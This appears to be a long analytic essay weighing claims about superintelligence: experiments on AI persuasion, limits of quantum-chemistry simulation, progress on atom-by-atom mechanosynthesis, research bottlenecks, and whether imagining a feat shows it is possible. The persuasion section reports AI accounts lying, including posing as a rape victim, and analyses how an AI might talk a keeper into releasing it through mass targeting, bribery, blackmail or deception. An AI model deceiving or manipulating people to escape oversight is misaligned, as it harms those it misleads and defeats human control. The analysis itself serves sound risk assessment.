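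Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users, though they sometimes succeeded while lying, including by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The forum's users didn't know they were talking to a machine, but they had asked for counter-arguments, which people rarely do.

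The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their volunteers again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The results may differ for other topics. Linch cites a 2024 study in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracies by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would keep an opinion in place for years.

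### When people become attached

Some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users protested without the model asking them to, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days.

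In a far more serious case, heard by a British court, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which encouraged him when he described himself as an assassin. Chail was psychotic and had bought the crossbow before he started using the chatbot, so its messages reinforced a plan he already had. In the United States, families of teenagers who died by suicide have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the products deepened the children's dependence and failed to protect them.

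These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to actions entirely against a person's interests, even when nobody designed it to. They are poor evidence of targeted persuasion, because the people involved selected themselves from a very large number of users.

### What might set a ceiling?

Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of reaching voters as well as persuading them. According to Simon's summary of their estimates, a chatbot campaign costs $48–75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but would not transform politics.

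Results from real campaigns are weaker still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent them chatbot messages. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. The second observation proves little, since advertisements can't respond to what a voter says and many other things affect an election. Linch weighs the laboratory results against the apparent lack of real-world effects and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional across all forms of persuasion.

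Lack of attention is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that people already consult. A chatbot that helps someone with work and health has that person's attention for hours a week. The covert experiment shows that such attention doesn't automatically turn into influence, but it tested only one way of using that attention.

Prior commitments also limit persuasion. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* describes an experiment from the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement, but far less than the 13-point shift on British policy proposals, which most people presumably cared less about. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that AI could make people less confident in their views for up to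 21 days but couldn't make them more confident. If this holds generally, an AI could make people doubt their views more easily than it could turn them into devoted followers.

Strong belief doesn't always protect people from persuasion, though. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had an AI discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed it involved fraud, and the firmest believers changed their views the most. This may be partly because their views had the most room to change. People may also resist persuasion less when they know it comes from a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed their partner was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

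In ordinary life, people also hear from opponents and ask their friends. The correction that undid the false conspiracy arguments shows how effective a rebuttal can be. But opponents can answer only the arguments they know about, and a private conversation leaves no public record. A persuader can also ask for secrecy, as fraudsters do, or become the friend the person consults.

AI Impacts suggests that the unpredictability of brains limits how persuasive a superintelligence could be. A superintelligence might run a copy of its target, test thousands of messages on the copy, and send the one that worked. If an exact copy is impossible, so is this method, and AI Impacts thinks the ceiling on persuasion may be fairly low. But a persuader without a copy can still rehearse on thousands of similar people and adjust its approach after every reply, much as a machine can keep a pinball on course by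 correcting it at each bounce.

AI Impacts suggested checking the conjecture against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not done so. One case is the Korean War, in which Chinese captors controlled what American prisoners read, heard and ate, in many cases for more than two years, and put them through political instruction. After the armistice, 21 refused to go home and about 3,700 returned. Many others had cooperated in smaller ways, so the figure of 21 understates the captors' influence, and better persuaders might have had more success. But such close control over a person's surroundings evidently doesn't guarantee conversion.

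### Choosing whom to persuade

Most of these obstacles matter less to a persuader that can choose its targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to some dangerous request. An AI that has to persuade a particular keeper has a 0.01% chance of success if the keeper is typical. If it can approach 100,000 people instead, an average of ten would agree, and the chance that nobody does is about one in 22,000.

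In Tadepalli's campaign figures, 1.7% of voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every million people contacted, that would be 1,700 to 3,400 people willing to spend an hour with a political chatbot. That would do little to win an election, but it would give a recruiter who needed five helpers a large pool to choose from.

People can also be made to act by means other than argument. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* contends that bribery and blackmail work best, because the target doesn't have to believe that the act is good. Deception takes fewer resources than either. Americans reported losing more than $6.5 billion to investment fraud in 2024, according to the FBI, and most of the victims presumably thought they were serving their own interests. Criminals can already persuade selected targets to act against their interests,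 and an AI could do the same in many more conversations at once.

Institutions can make selection harder by requiring several people to agree. If each of two keepers has a 5% chance of giving in, and they decide independently, both will give in once in 400 attempts on average. The protection is weaker in practice, since an argument that works on one may work on the other, and the first to give in can help persuade the second.

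### A limit for ideal listeners

Economists have proved a limit on persuasion, but it applies to a listener more careful than any real person. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied a persuader who decides in advance what evidence to produce, facing a listener who knows how the persuader decides and updates by Bayes' rule. Let the listener begin with a probability *p* that some claim is true, and act only if that probability reaches *q*. Evidence that can raise such a listener's belief must also be able to lower it, so that the average stays at *p*. The chance that the listener acts therefore can't exceed

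*p*/*q*.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a judge who thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. A prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants in every hundred, along with 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but because half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, the judge convicts all 60. No design can produce more than 60 convictions per hundred defendants. By the same reasoning, a keeper who thinks an AI has a 1% chance of being safe, and would release it only at 90%, would release even a superintelligent AI at most about 1.1% of the time.

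Real listeners don't meet these conditions. They don't know how the AI selects its evidence, and Hackenburg's volunteers couldn't tell when the AI was making evidence up. The theorem also doesn't cover bribes, because a bribe changes how sure the listener needs to be. But no argument can persuade a keeper who never reads the messages, so "anyone of anything" is false if taken literally.

For the people in between, the experiments support the narrower claim that AI persuades willing listeners more than expert humans do, by text, on matters where the listeners have little at stake. A superintelligence could very likely improve on that. No experiment has tested whether a machine could make a chosen person do something ruinous, and ethics committees probably wouldn't approve one.

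## How fast could designs become working technology?

The humans who design molecular machines in *That Alien Message* build no prototypes, so they must calculate how every part will behave. Engineers can often do this for a bridge but rarely for a new drug or material, partly because the equations that govern molecules are hard to solve.

### Too many electrons to write down

The properties of ordinary matter follow from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926. It describes electrons by a wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so a calculation can't treat them one at a time. If a computer divides space into *K* points in each of three directions, *N* electrons have *K*^(3*N*) possible arrangements.

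The computational physicist titotal uses this growth to argue that a superintelligence could know every relevant law of physics and still be unable to work out the consequences. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a grid with only ten points in each direction, their wave function has 10⁸⁴ entries, about ten thousand times the number of atoms in the observable universe. titotal's second example is titanium dioxide, which the argument says has 1,000 electrons in its repeating unit. The most common form has 76, which still gives 10²²⁸ entries.

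These numbers rule out writing down the whole wave function, but a chemist usually wants a single number, such as the energy of a molecule, and might be able to calculate it without the whole function. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that a fast general method for finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons would also solve every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. Most experts think no such method exists, even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. The result also concerns only the worst case. The hard cases in the proof involve electrons in specially chosen magnetic fields, so real materials may be easier.

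### What the approximations give up

The most popular shortcut is density functional theory, or DFT. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, or how much charge there is at each point in space. On the grid above, the density of the salt unit has 1,000 entries instead of 10⁸⁴. But nobody knows the exact rule for turning a density into an energy, so physicists approximate the part that comes from electrons interacting. The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a gas with the same density everywhere.

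titotal judges these methods by how well they predict band gaps. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A slower method called GW does much better, but in a 2006 comparison it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee the gap of an arbitrary material to within 1%.

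The table gives titotal's illustration of the computing time on a small supercomputer. The work grows as *N*³ for LDA and *N*⁴ for GW.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A million times more computing power would let the GW approximation handle about 32 times as many electrons in the same time. But more power wouldn't remove the errors that come from the approximation itself; that would require a better method.

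Readers of titotal's analysis objected that people could have said the same about proteins before AlphaFold. The exact equations were too hard to solve and the approximate models were poor, but a neural network then outperformed them all. titotal replied that AlphaFold only showed that the best achievable accuracy for proteins was higher than people had thought, and that another problem might be harder. The reply is fair, but it also means the errors of present methods are weak evidence about the errors of future ones.

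The objection leaves out the archive of measured structures used to train AlphaFold. It held roughly 170,000 entries that laboratories had taken half a century to collect, and few properties of materials have anything like it. Researchers often train networks on DFT results instead, but those networks inherit DFT's errors. To avoid this, Microsoft used slower but more accurate calculations in 2025 to train Skala, a learned replacement for the approximate part of DFT. For small molecules, Skala's predictions of the energy needed to pull all the atoms apart are off by roughly 0.04 electronvolts on average, which meets the standard chemists call chemical accuracy. An error of that size still changes the predicted speed of a reaction at room temperature by a factor of about five.

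A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem. Ten quantum bits can record which of 1,000 points an electron occupies, so 280 could hold the state of the salt unit's 28 electrons. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a quantum computer could also simulate how such a system changes over time without the work growing exponentially with the system's size. Finding the lowest-energy state would remain hard in the worst case, and long calculations need quantum bits that are far more reliable than the hardware provides without error correction.

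Even an exact solution wouldn't give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon. That depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, which someone has to measure.

Designers can work around much of this because they only have to predict the materials they choose to use. They can pick materials whose properties are easy to calculate and leave a margin for error, much as professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. Rough calculations can also narrow the search. titotal describes screening thousands of candidate materials with a quick calculation that eliminates 90% of them, checking the survivors with a slower one, and making only the last few in a laboratory.

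### Drexler, Smalley and the sticky fingers

The machines in Yudkowsky's story are a version of molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler imagined "assemblers" that would hold reactive molecules precisely in place until they bonded, and that could build almost anything this way, including more assemblers. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a later version, a factory perhaps small enough for a desktop that would turn simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas into diamond-like products.

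Assemblers would have to work in enormous numbers, because even a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. One arm placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need about 800 million years to place them all. A million billion arms would need 25 seconds. If each arm could copy itself, one arm would become that many after 50 doublings.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that assemblers were physically impossible. He argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) contains the letters in which he and Drexler argued about this.

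Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells guide reactions without gripping each atom, because the atoms in a molecule are bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that water destroys, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that an assembler working without water would need a chemistry that nobody knew.

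Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together in a vacuum, and keeping everything else away would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said they would seldom react in the intended way. All their atoms have to move along one particular path, and a push in a few directions doesn't control that path. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

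By the end of the exchange, Smalley's case was no longer a proof of impossibility. Bacteria are molecular machines that copy themselves, so physics permits such machines. Smalley would have had to show that it rules out dry, rigid ones specifically, and he didn't. His claim that the list of workable reactions is probably short is a prediction about chemistry that experiments can test. But Drexler hadn't shown how to build the machines either. He expected the reactions to run at millions per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer, based entirely on theory.

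### Ten months on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to turn Drexler's idea into hardware. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally sell nanofactories by 2030. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) reviews how the project went. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for microscopic machines of diamond-like material that a hostile AI might build.

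Almost all the work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms on two germanium atoms and presses the pair onto a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface readily, but when the tool pulls away, tearing the pair off takes less energy than leaving it behind. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later paper by the group reported that more advanced simulations of the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

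The only experimental team to take part, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few blurred images. The microscope scans the surface with a tip that should end in a single atom. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Without clear images, the team could not have told whether an atom was in the right place.

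None of the theoretical papers had warned of this. titotal thinks only an expert in such experiments could have foreseen it, which is good evidence against getting from theory to a working factory in one step. In 2023, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

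### Carbon on silicon

Three years later, part of titotal's review is out of date, because CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has found a way around the problem of the damaged tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the method. The researchers scatter identical tall molecules over a surface and lower a flat silicon chip towards them, instead of holding one sharp tip over a flat sample. Each molecule serves as both a microscope tip that images the chip and a tool that can change it. They make the molecules with ordinary chemistry, so a fresh tool is always nearby.

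*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using the method to place carbon at chosen sites. The researchers start with a hydrogen-covered silicon chip at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They remove two hydrogen atoms to expose a reactive site, and take off the iodine atom that protects the tool's carbon pair. Then they switch off the voltage and bring the chip closer to the tool, 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the chip back, the bond between the tool and the carbon breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

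The first step worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Cowie and colleagues also placed 18 carbon atoms in an X, and made chains of four by adding a second pair to the first. The four placements needed to build two such chains side by side had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four should succeed about 70% of the time. At two atoms per placement, a machine of a million carbon atoms would take 500,000 placements. To have an even chance of building one without a mistake, the tools could fail only about once in 720,000 attempts, unless they could repair their errors.

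Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) used the same tool on bare silicon in a companion experiment. It left carbon behind in only 54% of attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead, so they could seldom plan more than about five steps ahead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, and it succeeded in all 163 attempts. They used it to carve an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms, and once to correct an error by removing a stray atom.

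The two experiments also show that calculation is a better guide for a designer when it predicts a wide margin between possible outcomes. For the carbon to stay on the chip, the tool's bond between germanium and carbon must break before the new bond between carbon and silicon. The calculated strengths of the two bonds differed by only 0.03 to 0.06 electronvolts, too little to predict reliably which would break first, and if anything they implied the wrong order. Simulating the whole movement did reproduce the observed result. For the redesigned tool, Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the calculated difference to 0.3 electronvolts, and the tool behaved as they expected.

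These results weaken Smalley's objection because they show precise chemistry on a dry surface in a vacuum. So far there are a few such reactions, all on silicon and mostly near absolute zero, although the removal tool also worked at 77 kelvin. titotal's review described the old tool designs as useless for building a nanofactory until imaging improved. Yet the new tool, like those designs, carries a carbon pair on germanium, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the work to two decades of theory by Freitas and Merkle, who co-wrote the new papers. The company has a commercial interest in the results and keeps the underlying data private.

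Nobody has yet placed carbon on diamond in this way, run many tools in parallel, or built a tool that makes another tool. There is no known physical barrier to nanofactories, but there is also no known way to build them. AI may shorten the search for one. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules, which otherwise requires a patient expert.

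### What intelligence has to wait for

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out a general account of why invention takes time. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that it would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would change little. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence is worth little when something else is in short supply. He lists five such things:

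- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
- data, since particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test;
- intrinsic complexity, since even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, rules for clinical trials and people's habits;
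- physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

Only the last of these is absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for example by finding a test on cells that can replace a test on animals, or by building the larger accelerator. The human constraints also depend on the AI's cooperation. An AI that didn't care about the law wouldn't wait for permission, although it would still need people or robots to run the laboratory.

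For biology, Amodei guesses that such an AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He attributes more than half of the field's progress to about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments would still have to run in sequence.

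### If thinking took no time

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. Let *w* be the share of a project that consists of unavoidable waiting, and suppose that everything else goes *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

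In a ten-year project with three years of waiting, *w* is 30%. If thinking goes ten times faster, the other seven years shrink to 0.7 and the project takes 3.7 years. If thinking takes no time, the project still takes three years, which is only 3.3 times faster.

| Share of unavoidable waiting | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
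| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

By this formula, Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up in biology can be right only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most 10% of the time that progress now takes. He doubts a hundredfold speed-up, which amounts to saying that the share is above 1%, but nobody has measured it.

### An 18-month design and a ten-year drug

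The drug rentosertib, developed to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of how the time can divide. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico selects the molecule, after about 18 months of work | February 2021 |
| First volunteer takes it | November 2021 |
| Results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients | June 2025 |
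| First patient in a Phase 3 trial | September 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

The last date assumes that approval will take another three to four years, which Insilico reports is what the trial's lead investigator expects. In the 2025 results, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The groups were so small that the true difference could be much larger or smaller, which is why the company needs the bigger trial.

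Design took about a year and a half of the ten or eleven years the drug took in total. An AI that could have designed the molecule instantly would have made the whole process only about 1.2 times faster. Each patient in the 2025 trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the remaining time went on animal tests, recruitment, permissions and analysis, and a better-organised system could shorten several of these.

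Other recent cases show a similar imbalance. In August 2025, researchers at MIT reported using AI to generate more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They made 24 of them in the laboratory, and seven killed bacteria selectively. Earlier that year, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching and proving the same explanation. The group had not yet published it, although one of their earlier papers contained part of the answer. José Penadés, who led the work, said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years, but the group would still have had to do the experiments that proved it.

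Testing hardly slows the work when the product is information, such as software or a mathematical proof. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A computer can run the new program's tests in minutes, and it can check a proof without waiting for a physical process such as cell growth. Progress in software and mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the pace of medicine or manufacturing.

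### Fewer experiments, and more at once

Amdahl's formula treats the waiting as fixed, but better thinking can reduce it. Suppose the three years of waiting in the ten-year project consist of six experiments of six months each, and thinking takes no time. If a better designer needs only two experiments, the project takes one year instead of three. If the six experiments don't depend on one another, the designer can run them all at once and finish in six months, 20 times faster than the original plan.

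Drug development could save many attempts this way. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a company needs an average of ten attempts for each success. If better design raised the success rate to one in two, it would need only two. Better drugs are also quicker to test, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, and points to the speed of the COVID vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough for approval.

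One commenter in the thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them, when a civilisation of fast minds would put far more thought into each one than humanity has ever put into anything. This is a good reason to doubt any particular estimate of unavoidable waiting, including the 30% in the example. But it doesn't show that a way around exists, and finding one may itself take experiments. titotal notes that building a large automated laboratory would be a massive project in its own right, and that much of practical research is working out why the last experiment failed. The cause may be something no theory predicts, such as a colleague contaminating the samples.

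Running more experiments at once shortens some kinds of waiting but not others. A trial that must record 300 deaths takes about three years with 1,000 patients who each have a 10% yearly risk of dying, and about one year with 3,000. But if doctors need to know whether a drug causes harm after five years, they must wait five years however many patients they enrol. Ageing is the extreme case, as Amodei recognises, because it takes decades. He hopes for a measurement that shows early whether a treatment is slowing ageing, but researchers would first have to find one that reliably predicts how long people will live.

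## Does imagining a superintelligence show that it is possible?

Drexler imagined self-copying assemblers in 1986, and forty years later nobody has built one or proved that nobody can. Most of the powers in stories about superintelligence also come from imagination. A writer describes a machine succeeding at something, readers notice no contradiction, and some of them take this as evidence that such a machine could exist. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether conceiving of something is evidence that it is possible, because many of their own arguments rely on that inference.

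"Possible" has several meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* describes as nested inside one another. The narrowest is physical possibility, which covers whatever the laws of nature allow. Metaphysical possibility also covers ways the world could have been under different laws. The widest, logical possibility, excludes only contradictions. An object moving at a billion metres a second is easy to imagine, and a universe with different laws might contain one, but it is physically impossible in ours because that is more than three times the speed of light.

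Claims about what an AI could do are claims about physical possibility, but philosophers who treat imagination as a guide to possibility usually mean metaphysical possibility. David Chalmers, one of the best-known defenders of this view, finds it very implausible that whatever people can conceive is physically possible.

### First impressions and full reflection

Chalmers calls something *prima facie conceivable* if a person who thinks about it finds no contradiction in it. It is *ideally conceivable* only if no better reasoning would ever reveal one. He argues that prima facie conceivability is an imperfect guide to possibility and that only ideal conceivability could be a reliable one.

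The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows that people can imagine something that is impossible. Before October 2026, computer scientists could find no contradiction in ETH or in its negation, and many trusted ETH. But ETH is false, and since a false mathematical statement could not have been true, it was impossible all along.

Chalmers also distinguishes failing to find a contradiction from positively imagining a situation in which a statement is true. Positive imagination is usually better evidence, but it goes wrong when the imagined scene contains only signs of success. For example, one can imagine a press conference at which a superintelligence claims to have written a program that solves the halting problem, the audience applauds, and a committee awards a prize. Turing proved that no such program exists, but the scene is consistent with his proof because it contains only an announcement,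 not a working program.

Things that make sense separately can also be impossible together. In a puzzle that José Benardete published in 1964, infinitely many grim reapers wait for a man who is alive just before noon. The first will kill him at 1 pm if he is still alive, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on. He can't survive past noon, because at any later moment some reaper's time has already passed. But no reaper can kill him, because an earlier one would already have done so. All-knowing machines have a similar problem. Wolpert showed that two machines can't each foresee every answer the other will give if people can choose the questions for each machine independently, even though it is easy to imagine either machine foreseeing the other's answers.

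### Transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen doubts that people can judge remote possibilities at all. According to Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he accepts that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. But he denies that they can know whether there could be a three-inch sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light.

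Someone trying to imagine transparent iron might picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize and holding up something that looks like glass. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), the same scene would fit a group of scientists playing a joke. Van Inwagen thinks that to imagine the iron itself, one would need as much detail as physicists use to explain superconductivity. He compares philosophers to people in prescientific times who could judge nearby distances well by eye and trusted the same skill for the Sun and stars.

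He also describes a map that marks some uninhabitable islands, but not necessarily all of them. A feat that violates no known limit may still be impossible, just as an unmarked island may still be uninhabitable.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reject van Inwagen's main argument, which assumes that people learn what is possible by imagining whole possible worlds. They think it is far from obvious that possible worlds exist. But they find another way to support a weaker claim that is still strong enough to justify his advice about method. *Modal epistemology made concrete* defends the use of conceivability against van Inwagen, so the dispute continues.

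His advice applies to stories about superintelligence because most of them resemble the Nobel speech. In *That Alien Message*, vials arrive by post and their contents assemble into machines, but the story doesn't describe a single molecule. The designers of diamond nanofactories simulated individual atoms, which is close to the level of detail van Inwagen demands, but they still didn't foresee that experimenters would be unable to repair the microscope's tip.

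Another reason for caution is that people can often imagine the opposite just as easily. For example, it is easy to imagine both a machine that could persuade any possible person and a possible person whom no machine could persuade. At most one can be possible, and being able to imagine both gives no reason to favor either.

Existing things are better evidence, since whatever exists is possible. Maciej Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk that shares its title with Bostrom's book, begins his account of Bostrom's case by observing that thinking minds exist. He adds that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. Chess programs and the AI systems that refuted ETH show directly that machines can outdo people at particular intellectual tasks.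 This evidence makes it reasonable to expect superintelligence, in the sense of a mind far better than any human's, but it doesn't show how much better a mind could be. Cegłowski says that the limit might be twice human intelligence or sixty thousand times, and that nobody knows how to find out.

### The charge of magic

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) complains that when he questions how dangerous a future AI would be, people tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He imagines someone handing Isaac Newton an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play church music and display his own *Principia*, but he can't explain how. Since he doesn't know how it works, he can't tell what its limits are. He might suppose that it will run forever without recharging, or that it can turn lead into gold. Brooks concludes that once a technology seems like magic, nobody can refute any claim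 about it, and arguments that rely on it are a matter of faith.

Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes a similar criticism from Cegłowski, who calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment". He also objects to what he calls woolly definitions. In remarks quoted by Global Nerdy, he argues that without a definition of intelligence nobody knows whether it can be maximised, and that a mind much smarter than a human's might be crippled by despair.

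Claims about what a superintelligence could do are untestable whenever someone defines a superintelligence by its successes. Suppose a writer claims that a superintelligence could talk its way out of any confinement. If a very capable machine then fails, the writer can reply that it wasn't a superintelligence, so no experiment could count against the claim. The claim becomes testable once the writer describes the feat without referring to the agent, for example as persuading nine out of ten trained keepers to open the door within two hours, using only text.

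Cegłowski's remark about experiments is out of date. Since 2016, researchers have measured how far AI can change people's opinions and how its forecasts compare with those of experts. These tests provide little evidence about the best possible machine, but they can show what limits a machine, such as how fast people read.

Newton's ignorance could also lead him to underestimate the device. He might never guess that it could connect him with someone on another continent. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of lessons. AI has since translated a very large program from one programming language to another. If nobody knows a technology's limits, confident claims that it will be weak deserve as much suspicion as claims that it will be all-powerful. The despairing genius is also imaginary, so it is no better supported than the all-powerful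 machine.

Many of the people Brooks and Cegłowski criticise don't claim unlimited power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, concedes in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that all the computing power in the universe couldn't crack a 2048-bit RSA key by brute force. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* says an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. Brooks's objection doesn't apply to this position unless the people who hold it assume unlimited powers when they describe what the AI would do.

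### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

A forecast can be testable even if the forecaster can't describe how it will come true. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he would guess the same chess moves for Garry Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, because for either player he would pick whatever move looked best to him. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss would count against that prediction. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive without knowing which turns the friend will take.

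This is a good answer to anyone who insists that a prediction of AI's success must include the AI's plan. Chess ratings make such predictions numerically. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

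A chess rating summarizes a player's results in earlier games. People expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten other strong players under the same rules. An imagined superintelligence has no such results, and the person imagining it has simply assigned it a rating.

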